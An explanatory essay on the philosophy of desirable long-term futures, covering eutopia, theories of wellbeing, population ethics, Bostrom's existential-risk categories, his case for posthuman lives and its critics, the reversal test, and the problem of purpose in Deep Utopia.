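# Utopia and the question of what kind of future is worth creating

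## What it means to ask which future is worth creating

Philosophers who write about the long-run future ask what humanity should want if it survives and gains nearly all the technology that physics allows. The subject draws on ethics, theories of wellbeing, and a tradition of imagining ideal societies that takes its name from Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516). Two prominent philosophers in the recent work are Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, and William MacAskill, who writes for the research group Forethought.

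Suppose we could choose between a guaranteed future and a gamble. In the guaranteed future, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended and nature has recovered. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, call this future "common-sense utopia". The gamble offers a 60% chance of one of the very best futures humanity could reach and a 40% chance of extinction in the near term. Most people would presumably take the guarantee. On the view Moorhouse and MacAskill reach, we should hope for the gamble over many futures that seem wonderful, though they grant that this is not intuitively obvious.

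That choice involves three different questions. The first is what makes a life in the far future good for the person who lives it, such as bliss or difficult achievement. The second is what makes a whole civilisation good, and the answer need not follow from the quality of the lives in it. In a civilisation made up of one superb life copied a trillion times, every life would go as well as a life can. But if diversity matters, as Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that it may, the civilisation as a whole could lose almost all its value.

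Whether anyone should aim at such a future is a separate question. Someone can believe that the gamble is the more valuable prospect and still think it wrong to take. The collected series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes in a footnote between hoping for an outcome and choosing it, because a person might hold that nobody may take large risks on other people's behalf. People can also rank futures without committing to a detailed plan for one. MacAskill thinks we should act as if we had almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake (*Introducing Better Futures*, 2025).

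### No place, good place

Doubt about whether an ideal society is attainable is as old as the word "utopia". More built the word from the Greek *ou*, "not", and *topos*, "place". Thomas More Studies (2023) notes, from a letter he sent to Erasmus in October 1516, that the book's original title was *Nusquama*, which also means "no place". But listeners can also hear the Greek *eu*, "good", at the start of "utopia", and the book plays on this. The four editions More helped produce, from 1516 to 1518, all included a short poem, which the online edition The Open Utopia reprints. The poem is attributed to Anemolius, a name that comes from the Greek for "windy", but More may have written it himself. Its narrator is the island, which boasts that Plato only sketched an ideal city in words while it has made one out of laws and men, and concludes that its proper name is "Eutopie", a place of felicity.

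MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse have gone back to the spelling "eutopia" because "utopia" usually suggests a society that is perfect, unique and unattainable. They use "eutopia" to mean a very good future, which can have flaws, be one of several equally good futures, and have a real chance of coming about.

How good a future could be depends on what its inhabitants can do. Bostrom's term "technological maturity" is the standard one for a state in which control over nature is close to the maximum physically possible. A mature civilisation could, for example, cure every disease that the laws of physics allow anyone to cure. The idea is useful because it removes the usual explanation for a society's failings, a lack of means. The failings that remain come mostly from what people value and how they settle their conflicts. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) starts from this point and asks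 what people would live for once nobody needed their effort.

### What is good for a person

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is ultimately good *for* someone, as opposed to simply good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of the serenity of a Vermeer, which is good but not good for the painting. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families.

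Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Someone who enjoys every day of a quiet life is better off than a celebrated scientist who enjoys few of hers. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, only the duration and intensity of a pleasure count, so a faint pleasure that lasts long enough can outweigh all the pleasure in a human life. If a full human life of eighty years holds a million units of pleasure and a barely sentient oyster gets one unit a year, the oyster has the better life once it has lived more than a million years. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. Some hedonists accept the result. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid it by holding that some pleasures are of a higher quality than others, but this may introduce a value besides pleasantness.

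On the preference-satisfaction account, also called the desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. A woman who wants to write a great novel is better off if she writes one, and a convincing hallucination of having written it would not satisfy her desire. But people can want odd things. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. On this account, counting grass is the best life for her. The problem is more serious in a future where people can choose what to want. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a civilisation could engineer its members, and their children, to be content with circumstances that are mediocre compared with what was possible.

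Objective-list theorists think that some things, usually including knowledge and friendship, are good for people apart from any pleasure or satisfaction they bring. On this view, a person who comes to understand how the universe began is better off for it, even if she takes no delight in the knowledge. Critics often call the view elitist because it implies that things people neither want nor enjoy can be good for them. One response is to adopt a hybrid theory, on which knowledge benefits a person for its own sake, but only when she also wants or enjoys it. Another is to say that a theory can be elitist and true. List theorists can also include autonomy on the list, and a view about what is good for people does not by itself justify imposing it on them.

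These disagreements make little practical difference at present, because money, education and health tend to help people on all three accounts. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a contingent fact about our world that would no longer hold once a civilisation could design new kinds of being. Such a civilisation might fill the galaxy with what they call "happiness machines", beings in permanent bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. A list theorist could regard that future as having lost almost everything of value. But if hedonism is right, a galaxy of friends, scholars and artists would be wasteful, because the same resources could have supported far more bliss.

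### From lives to a civilisation

Even a settled theory of wellbeing would not determine how good a civilisation is, because possible futures differ in how many people they contain and in who those people are. A ranking of futures that takes this into account is called a population axiology. The philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out the main candidates in *Population axiology*, and two invented futures show how they can rank futures differently. The small future has 10 billion people, each with a lifetime wellbeing of 100. The crowded one has 2 trillion people, each with a lifetime wellbeing of 1. On this scale, a life below zero is not worth living.

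On the total view, the value of a population is the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing. That gives 1 trillion for the small future and 2 trillion for the crowded one, so the crowded one is better. The total view implies that for any population, however happy, some larger population would be better even though every life in it is barely worth living. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion.

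Critical-level theorists avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by subtracting a constant, the critical level, from each person's wellbeing before adding up. A new life then improves the world only if its wellbeing is above that level. With N people, average wellbeing w and critical level c, the value is N × (w − c). If c is 5, the small future is worth 950 billion and the crowded one minus 8 trillion. But adding one person in misery, at minus 10, changes the total by minus 15, while adding ten people with mildly good lives, at plus 3 each, changes it by minus 20. The theory therefore implies that it would be better to create the one miserable person than the ten mildly happy ones, which is known as the Sadistic Conclusion. Raising the critical level makes this problem worse, and lowering it brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion.

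Person-affecting views are based on the idea that an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody. Greaves quotes Jan Narveson's slogan, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, a couple who have a happy child do not improve the world if nobody else gains or loses. Someone who holds this view would treat the 40% chance of extinction in the opening gamble mainly as a 40% chance that people now alive die early, and would not count the countless people who would never be born.

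Greaves surveys theorems which prove, for various sets of initially compelling conditions, that no axiology can meet every condition in the set. She concludes that choosing an axiology seems to come down to which intuition one is least unwilling to give up. This work also holds fixed any goods other than wellbeing, such as a shared culture or people getting what they deserve. Welfarists think wellbeing is the only value, so someone who objects to the trillion identical lives only because they are identical is not a welfarist.

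### Value measured by gambles

Philosophers compare risky prospects using expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. A rescue with a 50% chance of saving ten people and a 50% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of five lives. Lives are an obvious unit here, but it is much less clear what it would mean for one entire future to be twice as good as another.

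Moorhouse and MacAskill define quantities of value through gambles. They give extinction the value 0 and a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, the value 1. A future in between has value p if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. If a gamble with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, then common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.6. If a 50–50 gamble is also better, the best feasible future is more than twice as good as common-sense utopia. They call any future worth at least 0.9 a eutopia.

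On some moral views, value grows in proportion to the resources that a civilisation puts to good use. Common-sense utopia uses the resources of only one solar system, so on these views a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better. That puts the value of common-sense utopia below 0.00001. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that such views can seem fanatical.

The method rests on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which applies when a ranking of prospects meets four conditions. The ranking must be complete, so that any two prospects can be compared, and transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. It must be continuous, meaning that any prospect ranked between two others is exactly as good as some gamble between them. It must also satisfy independence, which means that mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third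 never reverses their order. A ranking that meets these conditions determines a numerical scale, except for the choice of zero and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Reasonable people may reject one of the conditions. Some think that certain futures are incomparable, and others deny that outcomes are good or bad from an impartial standpoint at all, and on either view there is no such scale.

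On this definition, nobody can argue for the 50–50 gamble by saying that eutopia is more than twice as good as the guaranteed future, because "more than twice as good" just means that the gamble is better. The number is derived from a judgement about the gamble, including any aversion to risk behind that judgement. Reasons for the judgement have to come from elsewhere, such as a theory of wellbeing or of populations.

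### Existential catastrophe

Extinction is the zero point of that scale, but Bostrom has long argued that it is not the only way to lose the future. In a 2013 paper in the journal *Global Policy* he defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life too early, or to ruin, drastically and for good, its chances of developing in a desirable way. An existential catastrophe is what happens when such a risk comes true, and Bostrom distinguished four kinds:

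- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, for example in an engineered pandemic.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses and nobody manages to rebuild it.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines without conscious experience replace human beings, and the result is a rich and capable civilisation with nobody in it to enjoy anything.
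- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then wrecks them for good, say in a later war.

Flawed realisation is a catastrophe because the future is so much worse than it could have been. By definition it involves no shortage of technology, and it need not involve a disaster in the ordinary sense. The definition of existential risk has therefore always included the quality of the future, which is easy to forget when people use the term as a synonym for the risk of extinction.

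MacAskill counts humanity as surviving if it avoids a future of near-zero value this century, and he uses "Flourishing" for how good the future is above that threshold. If the future were permanently stuck at 5% of the best feasible value, MacAskill would count humanity as surviving but flourishing very little. By Bostrom's definition, humanity would arguably have suffered an existential catastrophe, because it would have lost most of its potential for good.

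Whether a future counts as flawed realisation also depends on the disputes about wellbeing and population. Some hedonists would consider a galaxy of happiness machines a great success, while many objective list theorists would consider it a disaster. On the total view, a contented civilisation that never leaves its own solar system loses nearly all the value it could have had. Someone who is neutral about creating happy people may see no loss.

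## Bostrom's case that life could be far better than any human life

Bostrom looks for utopia in what people can think and feel, and in how long they can go on doing so, rather than in laws and customs, as Thomas More did. *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), which he drafted around 2006 and was still revising in 2020, is written as a message from someone who does not exist yet. It opens "Dear Human" and ends "Your Possible Future Self". The narrator writes on behalf of many possible people, all of whom depend on the reader to become real. Some are what living readers could become, and others are artificial persons whom somebody might create.

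The narrator asks the reader to remember the best moment of her life, and the thought that sometimes comes with such moments, that life could always be like this. Routine soon returns, because human beings aren't built for lasting bliss. The narrator claims to live a life as far beyond that moment as the real sun is beyond the word "sun" written in yellow ink. The reader can't picture such a life, but the memory gives her some idea of the direction in which her own could improve.

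The narrator urges three transformations, all through technology. The first is to secure life by defeating ageing, infection and violence, and eventually by moving minds to something more durable than flesh. The narrator considers any death before the heat death of the universe premature if the life is good. The second is to expand cognition, which includes both general intelligence and special faculties such as humour and the ear for music. A world without music would be terribly impoverished, and the narrator suggests that we may already be missing other things like it because we lack the faculties for them. The third is to elevate wellbeing by reworking the brain so that people enjoy everything they do. The narrator takes it for granted that ending the worst suffering is urgent, and argues that it is also imperative to raise the highest levels of wellbeing.

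The narrator warns against rushing this last project, because every emotion has a function and removing fear or sadness may damage whatever depended on it. The narrator advises people to go easy on "paradise-engineering" until they are wise enough to do it properly, and fears that pursuing utopia will bring out the worst in them. The letter offers no blueprint or timetable.

### The argument for posthuman lives

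Bostrom (2008) gives the argument behind the letter in a longer paper, *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity that greatly exceeds the most any current human could reach without new technology. He considers three such capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers memory and reasoning, as well as the appreciation of things such as music and mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people. Because one such capacity is enough, an otherwise ordinary person who stayed vigorous for 500 years would count as posthuman.

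Bostrom defends two theses. One is that some posthuman lives would be very good for the beings who live them. The other is that it could be very good for most people now alive to become posthuman. He leaves out feasibility, cost, risk and the effects on society, so the argument can succeed completely without showing that anybody should build the technology. It runs roughly like this:

1. People already want longer health, better minds and richer emotional lives, and they go to great effort and expense to get them.
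2. Those who have the most of a capacity, and so are best placed to judge it, tend to want still more.
3. It would be implausible for the value of further gains to run out just where the present human range ends.
4. So some posthuman lives would probably be very good.
5. A human being could acquire posthuman capacities while remaining the same person and keeping her most important commitments.
6. So it could be very good for most people to become posthuman.

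Bostrom calls the argument defeasible, meaning that further information could overturn it. He accepts that wanting something doesn't make it good, even when the best judges want it.

The evidence is best for healthspan. In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64% said it would be worth reaching 100 even if they had to watch their diet, exercise and avoid alcohol and stress. Bostrom suspects that people answered the first question in a way that showed they had come to terms with death. Another possible explanation is that they were told to answer based on their own expectations of old age, and many people expect to be frail. Either way, the low figure is weak evidence that people don't want extra years in good health.

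A study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 offers better evidence. About 41% would not give up any of their remaining time to live in excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. These patients knew what late life is like, but they were thinking about months or years, and a posthuman healthspan could last centuries and might become boring. Bostrom also notes that if the fear of death is irrational, people close to death could be worse judges than the young.

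For cognition, he relies mainly on personal observation. A hundred dollars means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but a gifted musician seems at least as keen to improve as someone with no ear for music. Fame and money could explain this, so Bostrom imagines people in solitary confinement for life with books, instruments and paints. He guesses that the most talented would still work at least as hard at their talents as the others. But he notes that if people become talented by working hard, the talented may be those who cared most to begin with, and their enthusiasm would then be little evidence of the value of being talented.

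Emotion is the weakest of the three cases. Bostrom admits that it is hard to say what a posthuman level of emotional capacity would be, since very different characters can each be excellent. He suggests that there may be valuable emotions which no human brain can produce, and that we may be like a child who can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. Minds built differently from ours might also feel far greater bliss without becoming manic. But he takes no firm stand on whether any of this is possible. He falls back on the claim that most people could be much happier within the existing human range, which is a reason to want a better human life rather than a posthuman one. He also has no evidence here like that from the elderly patients, because nobody has felt the emotions in question.

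### Would the posthuman still be me?

A good life is not always good for you to acquire. Bostrom imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his. If a machine gradually replaced Bloggs's memories, goals and personality with Haydn's, Bloggs would arguably be dead, however well the resulting man's life went.

Someone could become posthuman without losing anything comparable to what Bloggs lost. Bostrom describes a person whose bad knee heals and whose concentration improves, and who gives up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone in a jazz band. By her 170th birthday she speaks a language that has grown out of English and can express thoughts no human could have. Bostrom thinks the case for her being the same person is strongest when the change adds capacities without removing any, happens gradually, and she freely chooses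 each step. It also helps if she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships, and if the change fits the story she tells about her own life.

The philosopher Walter Glannon has objected that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years or more. On his view, a future self matters to someone now only if memories and plans connect the two, and those connections would break over such a long period. Bostrom replies that people can have projects that take centuries and that better memories would preserve the links. He adds that Glannon's argument would also make it undesirable for a child to grow up, since adults don't remember being small children and small children don't make plans for decades ahead.

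Bostrom repeatedly compares becoming posthuman to growing up. On a generous standard of identity, an infant survives becoming an adult, and a human could likewise survive becoming posthuman. On a strict standard neither survives, but losing one's identity in that sense is no misfortune, because nobody thinks it bad for children to grow up. This is a good reply to the view that profound change is itself a kind of death, but it is less convincing about what an adult has to lose, since an adult can have a marriage, a vocation and a considered view of how to live, and a toddler has none of these. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman might be bad overall for someone like Mr Bloggs, who is devoted to a wife who badly wants him to stay human. He treats this as a special case, on the grounds that a posthuman could keep most human commitments, and perhaps keep them better.

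### Values that nobody can yet imagine

Bostrom argues that the range of lives open to posthumans is much larger than the human range, and that it would be surprising if all the best lives fell within the human range. He compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and a sea. Nobody has explored them, but the tribe could reasonably expect to find great riches there.

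That is a fair reason to expect some posthuman lives to be very good, and equally to expect some to be dreadful. Bostrom accepts that some would be horrible and claims only that others would be very good. The comparison is less helpful for judging whether those lives would be good by our standards. Timber and fresh water are useful to the villagers because they meet needs the villagers already have, but it isn't obvious that an emotion no human can feel would meet any need of ours.

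The philosopher Nicholas Agar raised a version of this doubt in a 2007 essay. Dogs have much better noses than we do, but we don't conclude that we should value the smells they value. Agar saw no more reason to adopt the values of posthumans, however superior their senses and intellects. *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007) contains two separate letters in reply. Bostrom's letter draws on David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you, roughly, if you would desire to desire it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, you can have values you don't yet know about. Bostrom agrees that we needn't defer to posthumans, who might be brilliant and morally corrupt. He claims instead that values we already hold can be fully realised only with posthuman capacities. People want to avoid cancer at 70, and they would have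 the same reason to avoid it at any later age. He estimates that if lethal diseases disappeared and other causes of death stayed the same, life expectancy would be about a thousand years.

This works well for health, which we already understand and want, but less well for unknown emotions. A person may need a different brain to be perfectly acquainted with such an emotion, and the same change might make her crave it. If it did, her approval afterwards wouldn't show that the emotion had been among her values all along.

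Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, treats radical enhancement as a transformative choice, one that changes the standards by which people later judge it. He finds it plausible that we can only choose by our current values. Those values usually include some willingness to let our values change, which is how people manage such choices in everyday life. He doubts that willingness is enough for a change this unprecedented, and sees some reason to proceed in small steps.

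Andy Miah makes a joke of the same difficulty in *Letter to Utopia, v1.0* (2007), a reply to an early version of Bostrom's letter, written in the voice of "Your Previous Self". In a postscript he reports a second letter, in which the utopians' apparent successors say that it has all gone wrong and that the first letter is a trick. The reader can't tell which correspondent to believe. Bostrom's narrator sincerely reports bliss, but a being engineered to be blissful would presumably report the same whatever else it had lost.

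Miah also doubts that bliss can be separated from some kinds of hardship. He thinks nobody should pursue the hardship of kidney stones, but he would like to keep the hardship of raising a child. His love for his partner has grown through what they endured together. Bostrom partly answers this by arguing that posthumans could still be vulnerable and limited, and could take on harder challenges as they became more able. This is hard to reconcile with the letter, in which the only trace of suffering is salt on the cheeks of people old enough to remember it.

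Miah responds to the advice to wait for wisdom by asking how anyone would know when they had enough. Humanity has often acted before it was ready, and he thinks this hasn't turned out too badly. He is also wary of any writer who claims to be a superior kind of being, given what such claims have led to in the past.

### Agar's objection from species

Agar developed his doubts into a book, *Humanity's End* (2010), which argues against radical enhancement. In a paper summarising the book, *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), he defines radical enhancement as raising human abilities far beyond what is currently possible. Blackford explains that the benchmarks for what is currently possible are people like Albert Einstein, the sprinter Usain Bolt, and Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Agar does not object to moderate enhancement, which would bring more people up to about those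 levels. He therefore opposes almost exactly what Bostrom defends.

Agar's central idea is species-relativism, the view that experiences members of one species are right to value may have no value for members of another. *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a post on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, reconstructs his argument as follows. Humans should promote or honour their own values. Radical enhancement may create beings who are no longer human, and their experiences may lack value for humans. Humans should therefore not pursue radical enhancement.

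Bostrom expects posthumans to go on enjoying chess and quantum physics, but Agar sees no basis for the prediction. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, finds Agar's objection persuasive, observing that chimpanzees are close relatives of ours, yet few humans take any joy in picking lice out of each other's hair. Bostrom answers this kind of worry by saying that someone who has learned to love Schoenberg can still delight in a folk song. That may be true of tastes within one human mind, but it is weaker evidence about a change as large as the one between chimpanzees and us.

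Even so, the argument has two gaps. The premises are only that radical enhancement *may* create lives without value for us, but the conclusion is that we should reject it. Agar connects them with a precautionary principle, which requires defenders of enhancement to show that bad outcomes are avoidable. But as Philosophical Disquisitions points out, following the philosopher Neil Manson, such a principle is only a template until someone specifies how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what the remedy is. A strict enough version would rule out almost anything new.

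The other gap concerns the species boundary. According to Bronstein, Agar defines a species as a group whose members can normally reproduce with one another and want to. It is hard to see why a boundary based on reproduction should limit what we can value. A healthy woman of 300 who had children with an ordinary man would have a posthuman capacity and could still belong to the human species. A drug could also transform someone's values without affecting their fertility.

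Agar's point is more convincing without the appeal to species. A large enough change to a mind might leave it with values that the original person would reject. Bostrom's preference for gradual, freely chosen steps addresses only part of this problem, because a person could approve of each step as she came to it and still reach an outcome she would have refused at the start.

### The reversal test

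People who oppose enhancement may have good reasons, or they may just favour things as they are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to tell which. They define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, and they cite a study of California electricity customers. Researchers offered the same six combinations of price and reliability to two groups, one of which had much more reliable service than the other. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% chose the service they already had, and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% preferred their own service, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service the other group had.

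Now suppose that a safe and affordable treatment would slightly raise everyone's intelligence, and a critic thinks the overall consequences would be bad. The test is to ask whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence slightly instead. Most critics would say no. Let V(x) be how good the consequences are when average intelligence is x, let x₀ be the present average, and let d be a small change. The critic believes both of these:

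V(x₀ + d) < V(x₀) and V(x₀ − d) < V(x₀)

So the critic thinks that present intelligence is at a local peak, where a small increase or decrease would make things worse. Few points on a typical curve are peaks, and it would be surprising if evolution and history had left us on one by accident. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the critic needs to explain why we are at a peak, and that without an explanation we have reason to suspect bias.

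Evolution has probably set the size of the human heart close to the best value for a human body. It is less likely to have done so for intelligence, because bigger brains once made births dangerous and needed more food when food was scarce, and both problems have eased. Evolution also favours whatever spreads genes, which may not be what makes lives go well.

Transition costs can also justify keeping things as they are. The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement, even though the metric system is better, because switching would be so expensive. Bostrom and Ord give the example of making everyone four inches taller. Clothes, vehicles and buildings suit people of the present height, and being taller has no obvious benefit that would make up for the cost of changing them. They argue that raising intelligence would bring one-time costs for new school curricula and harder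 games, but the benefits would be permanent.

That comparison is partly a matter of intuition, so they offer a second version, the double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water supply will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the effect, and it seems clear that people should take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and if nobody intervenes, everyone will become more intelligent than people are today. Hardly anyone would want to put poison back in the water to prevent this, so the higher level of intelligence seems better than the old one, even counting the costs of adjustment. The test gives a different result for height, since we might take growth hormone to stop ourselves shrinking and then stop taking it once the threat had passed.

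The poison story is persuasive, but some of our resistance may come from the horror of poisoning a water supply rather than from any view about intelligence. Bostrom and Ord recognise that the cases may differ morally in ways unrelated to consequences, and they limit their conclusion to consequences.

They also acknowledge that equality can create a peak, because inequality increases if a person of average welfare becomes either better or worse off than everyone else. Some critics pass the test. Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement partly because he thinks parents should be open to what they have not chosen, seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that critics can also meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and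 Ord overlook, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose.

The test puts the burden of proof on those who reject change in either direction, while Agar's precautionary principle puts it on those who propose the change. According to Bronstein, Agar considers it lazy to accuse people of status quo bias for pointing out possible problems. If a change is small and people can undo it, the burden seems to belong on those who reject it, as Bostrom and Ord argue, but Agar's rule is more attractive when the change is drastic and might be permanent.

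In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. This matters for Bostrom's larger case, since posthuman capacities are very large changes by definition. In another footnote, they suggest a way to address the problem. They describe a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and then a recovery, that leaves average intelligence far above today's, and ask at which point it would be right to refuse the therapy or keep the poison. It is hard to name one, but that may only be because we know so little about what life at those levels would be like.

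## Purpose when no human effort is needed

Many of the goods that Bostrom hopes posthumans will enjoy come from doing things, such as learning the saxophone or pursuing a project for centuries. At technological maturity, machines could do all of these things better. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what people would then live for. He assumes that humanity has built superintelligent AI safely and used it well, and leaves out how to get there. He told Greenberg (2024) in *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* that we should spend most of our time making sure we reach such a world, but that at some point somebody should ask what comes next.

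The book reads more like a novel than a treatise. An older Bostrom gives a week of lectures, with a chapter for each day, and three friends, Kelvin, Tessius and Firafix, sneak in and argue about them afterwards at the public baths. Handouts and fables interrupt the lectures. In one fable, a rich man leaves his fortune to a space heater, and the trustees, unsure how to benefit something with no preferences, gradually give it a mind. A dean cuts off the last lecture before Bostrom can reveal the meaning of life. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia*, the form let Bostrom keep some distance from his ideas and attack them from different sides. The form also makes it hard to tell how firmly he holds them. In a review, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) notes that the book has no central thesis.

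Bostrom thinks such a remote world can help us understand our values, much as a particle accelerator helps physicists find out what matter is made of. A woman who loves her job may not know whether she values the pay, the companionship or the feeling of being useful. A world that offered her pay and companionship without the job would separate them. He also hopes that anyone in a government or an AI laboratory who ever has to decide what future to aim for will read the book first.

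### From shorter hours to a world without tasks

John Maynard Keynes asked a smaller version of Bostrom's question in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He predicted that within a century people would be four to eight times richer and would need to work only about fifteen hours a week. He thought they would then have to find a good use for their freedom.

People have become much richer, but Bostrom estimates that they work only about 25% less. They have spent most of the gains on consumption, including goods they want because they want to have more than somebody else. If two billionaires each want the longest yacht in the world, no amount of economic growth can satisfy both.

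Bostrom doesn't expect such appetites to keep people employed. The owner of a 200-metre yacht may want a longer one when a rival launches one of 210 metres, but he can't earn the money by working if machines do every job better and more cheaply. Bostrom thinks nearly everyone could end up unemployed, even if they all still wanted more.

Several stages separate the world Keynes imagined from the one Bostrom has in mind. In a post-scarcity society, everyone has plenty of material goods. Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, where cheese rained from the sky, and the journalist Anthony Cuthbertson suggests in *AI and the meaning of life* that by their standards we already live there. In a post-work society, machines also do all the jobs, but people still have chores. Daniel Smith, in a blog post about Bostrom's book, notes that Bill Gates doesn't have to work but still has to brush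 his teeth and go to the gym. In a post-instrumental society, he wouldn't have to do those things either, because technology would look after his teeth and muscles.

In the last stage, which Bostrom calls a plastic world, people can also reshape their own bodies and minds. They have autopotency, the power to change their inner states at will, so they could remove boredom or a bad temper. Bostrom thinks humanity could in principle reach most of this without advanced AI, by writing separate software for every task, but that AI is a much easier route.

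He compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. People get up in the morning because they have rent to pay and children to feed. He worries that without such needs, we might become contented "pleasure blobs" whose lives have no structure.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy. A few jobs might survive it. He suggested to Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that people may want their priests, prostitutes and politicians to be human even if machines have the same skills. Other customers may care only that whoever serves them is conscious, and Chace, another reviewer, explains that a conscious machine could take those jobs too.

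Bostrom recommends a leisure culture for everyone who loses a job. Schools would prepare children to enjoy conversation, art, nature, sport and food rather than to be useful to an employer. The blog Bayesian Investor highlights his point that unemployment is not always a sign of failure. Nobody pities a child for not having a factory job, and many people look forward to retirement.

This is a good answer to shallow redundancy, but it depends on people being useful outside paid work, and that usefulness could also disappear. A retired man who looks after his grandchildren and grows vegetables is still helping his family. Under deep redundancy they wouldn't need his help, because machines would do even unpaid activities better than he could.

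Someone who spends a Saturday shopping for a coat wants one that suits her. If a machine knew her taste better than she did, it could send her the right coat, and she would probably choose a worse one herself. She would no longer have to shop to get a good coat, but she could still go because she enjoys browsing. She might also want to choose a present for a friend who would be touched that she had picked it out.

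Exercise would lose its usual purpose too. People run to stay healthy, look good and feel cheerful afterwards, and a mature civilisation could give them all three without exercise. Bostrom imagines, for example, tiny robots that condition the body during sleep. People would then run only because they like how it feels or want to do something physically hard themselves.

Learning would be much harder to replace. To put a language into someone's brain, a machine would first have to read the state of perhaps trillions of synapses and work out what they encode. It would then have to calculate which changes would add the language without damaging the person's memories or altering their personality too much, and physically make those changes. Bostrom thinks only a mature superintelligence could do this. Until one exists, reading and thinking remain the best way to learn. After that, people might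 still study for the pleasure of discovery, and Bostrom jokes that they could save some of their ignorance for a special occasion, like a rare bottle of champagne. But their studies would look rather like a game, because they could have the same knowledge at once without studying.

Parenting is the most disturbing case, because someone else's welfare is at stake. Bostrom writes that you might be "slightly harming your child" whenever you did some of the parenting yourself, since a machine would do it better. A parent who insisted on doing it anyway might be putting her own sense of purpose before her child's interests.

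Bostrom's best reply is that a relationship with a particular person can be valuable in itself. Suppose a robot secretly took a mother's place and her daughter never noticed. Many people would say that the daughter had lost something important, because she loved her mother and not whoever was best at the job. If they are right, a machine could be better at changing nappies and teaching arithmetic and still be unable to give the child everything she needs. This is a strong reason for parents to stay involved, though not to do every task themselves. As Bostrom recognises, raising children also could not fill a very long life. Twenty years of childcare would be only 2% of a thousand-year life.

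### Pleasure, contemplation and play

Bostrom proposes five "rings of defence" against a pointless existence. The first is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they imagine a drug addict on a dirty mattress. A mature civilisation could offer far greater pleasure without the squalor, and he told Greenberg that pleasure might ultimately be the most important thing. A hedonist could be satisfied with pleasure alone, but other people would want more, partly because a blissful life could be cut off from reality, as Robert Nozick's experience machine illustrates.

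The next ring is what Bostrom calls experience texture, the content of an experience as opposed to how pleasant it is. Two people might be equally happy while one stares at a wall and the other follows a beautiful proof. Bostrom wants people to take pleasure in beauty, truth and goodness, and notes that some traditions describe heaven as the joyful contemplation of God. *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how people with the refinement of a great literary critic could spend their lives reading great books and having perceptive opinions about them.

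Those readers would still only be spectators, so Bostrom adds autotelic activity, which people value for its own sake. *New Book Summary*, a newsletter about the book, gives games, art and relationships as examples. An amateur pianist may know that a recording of a sonata sounds better than her own playing, but she wants to play it herself, so a machine that played it for her would not help.

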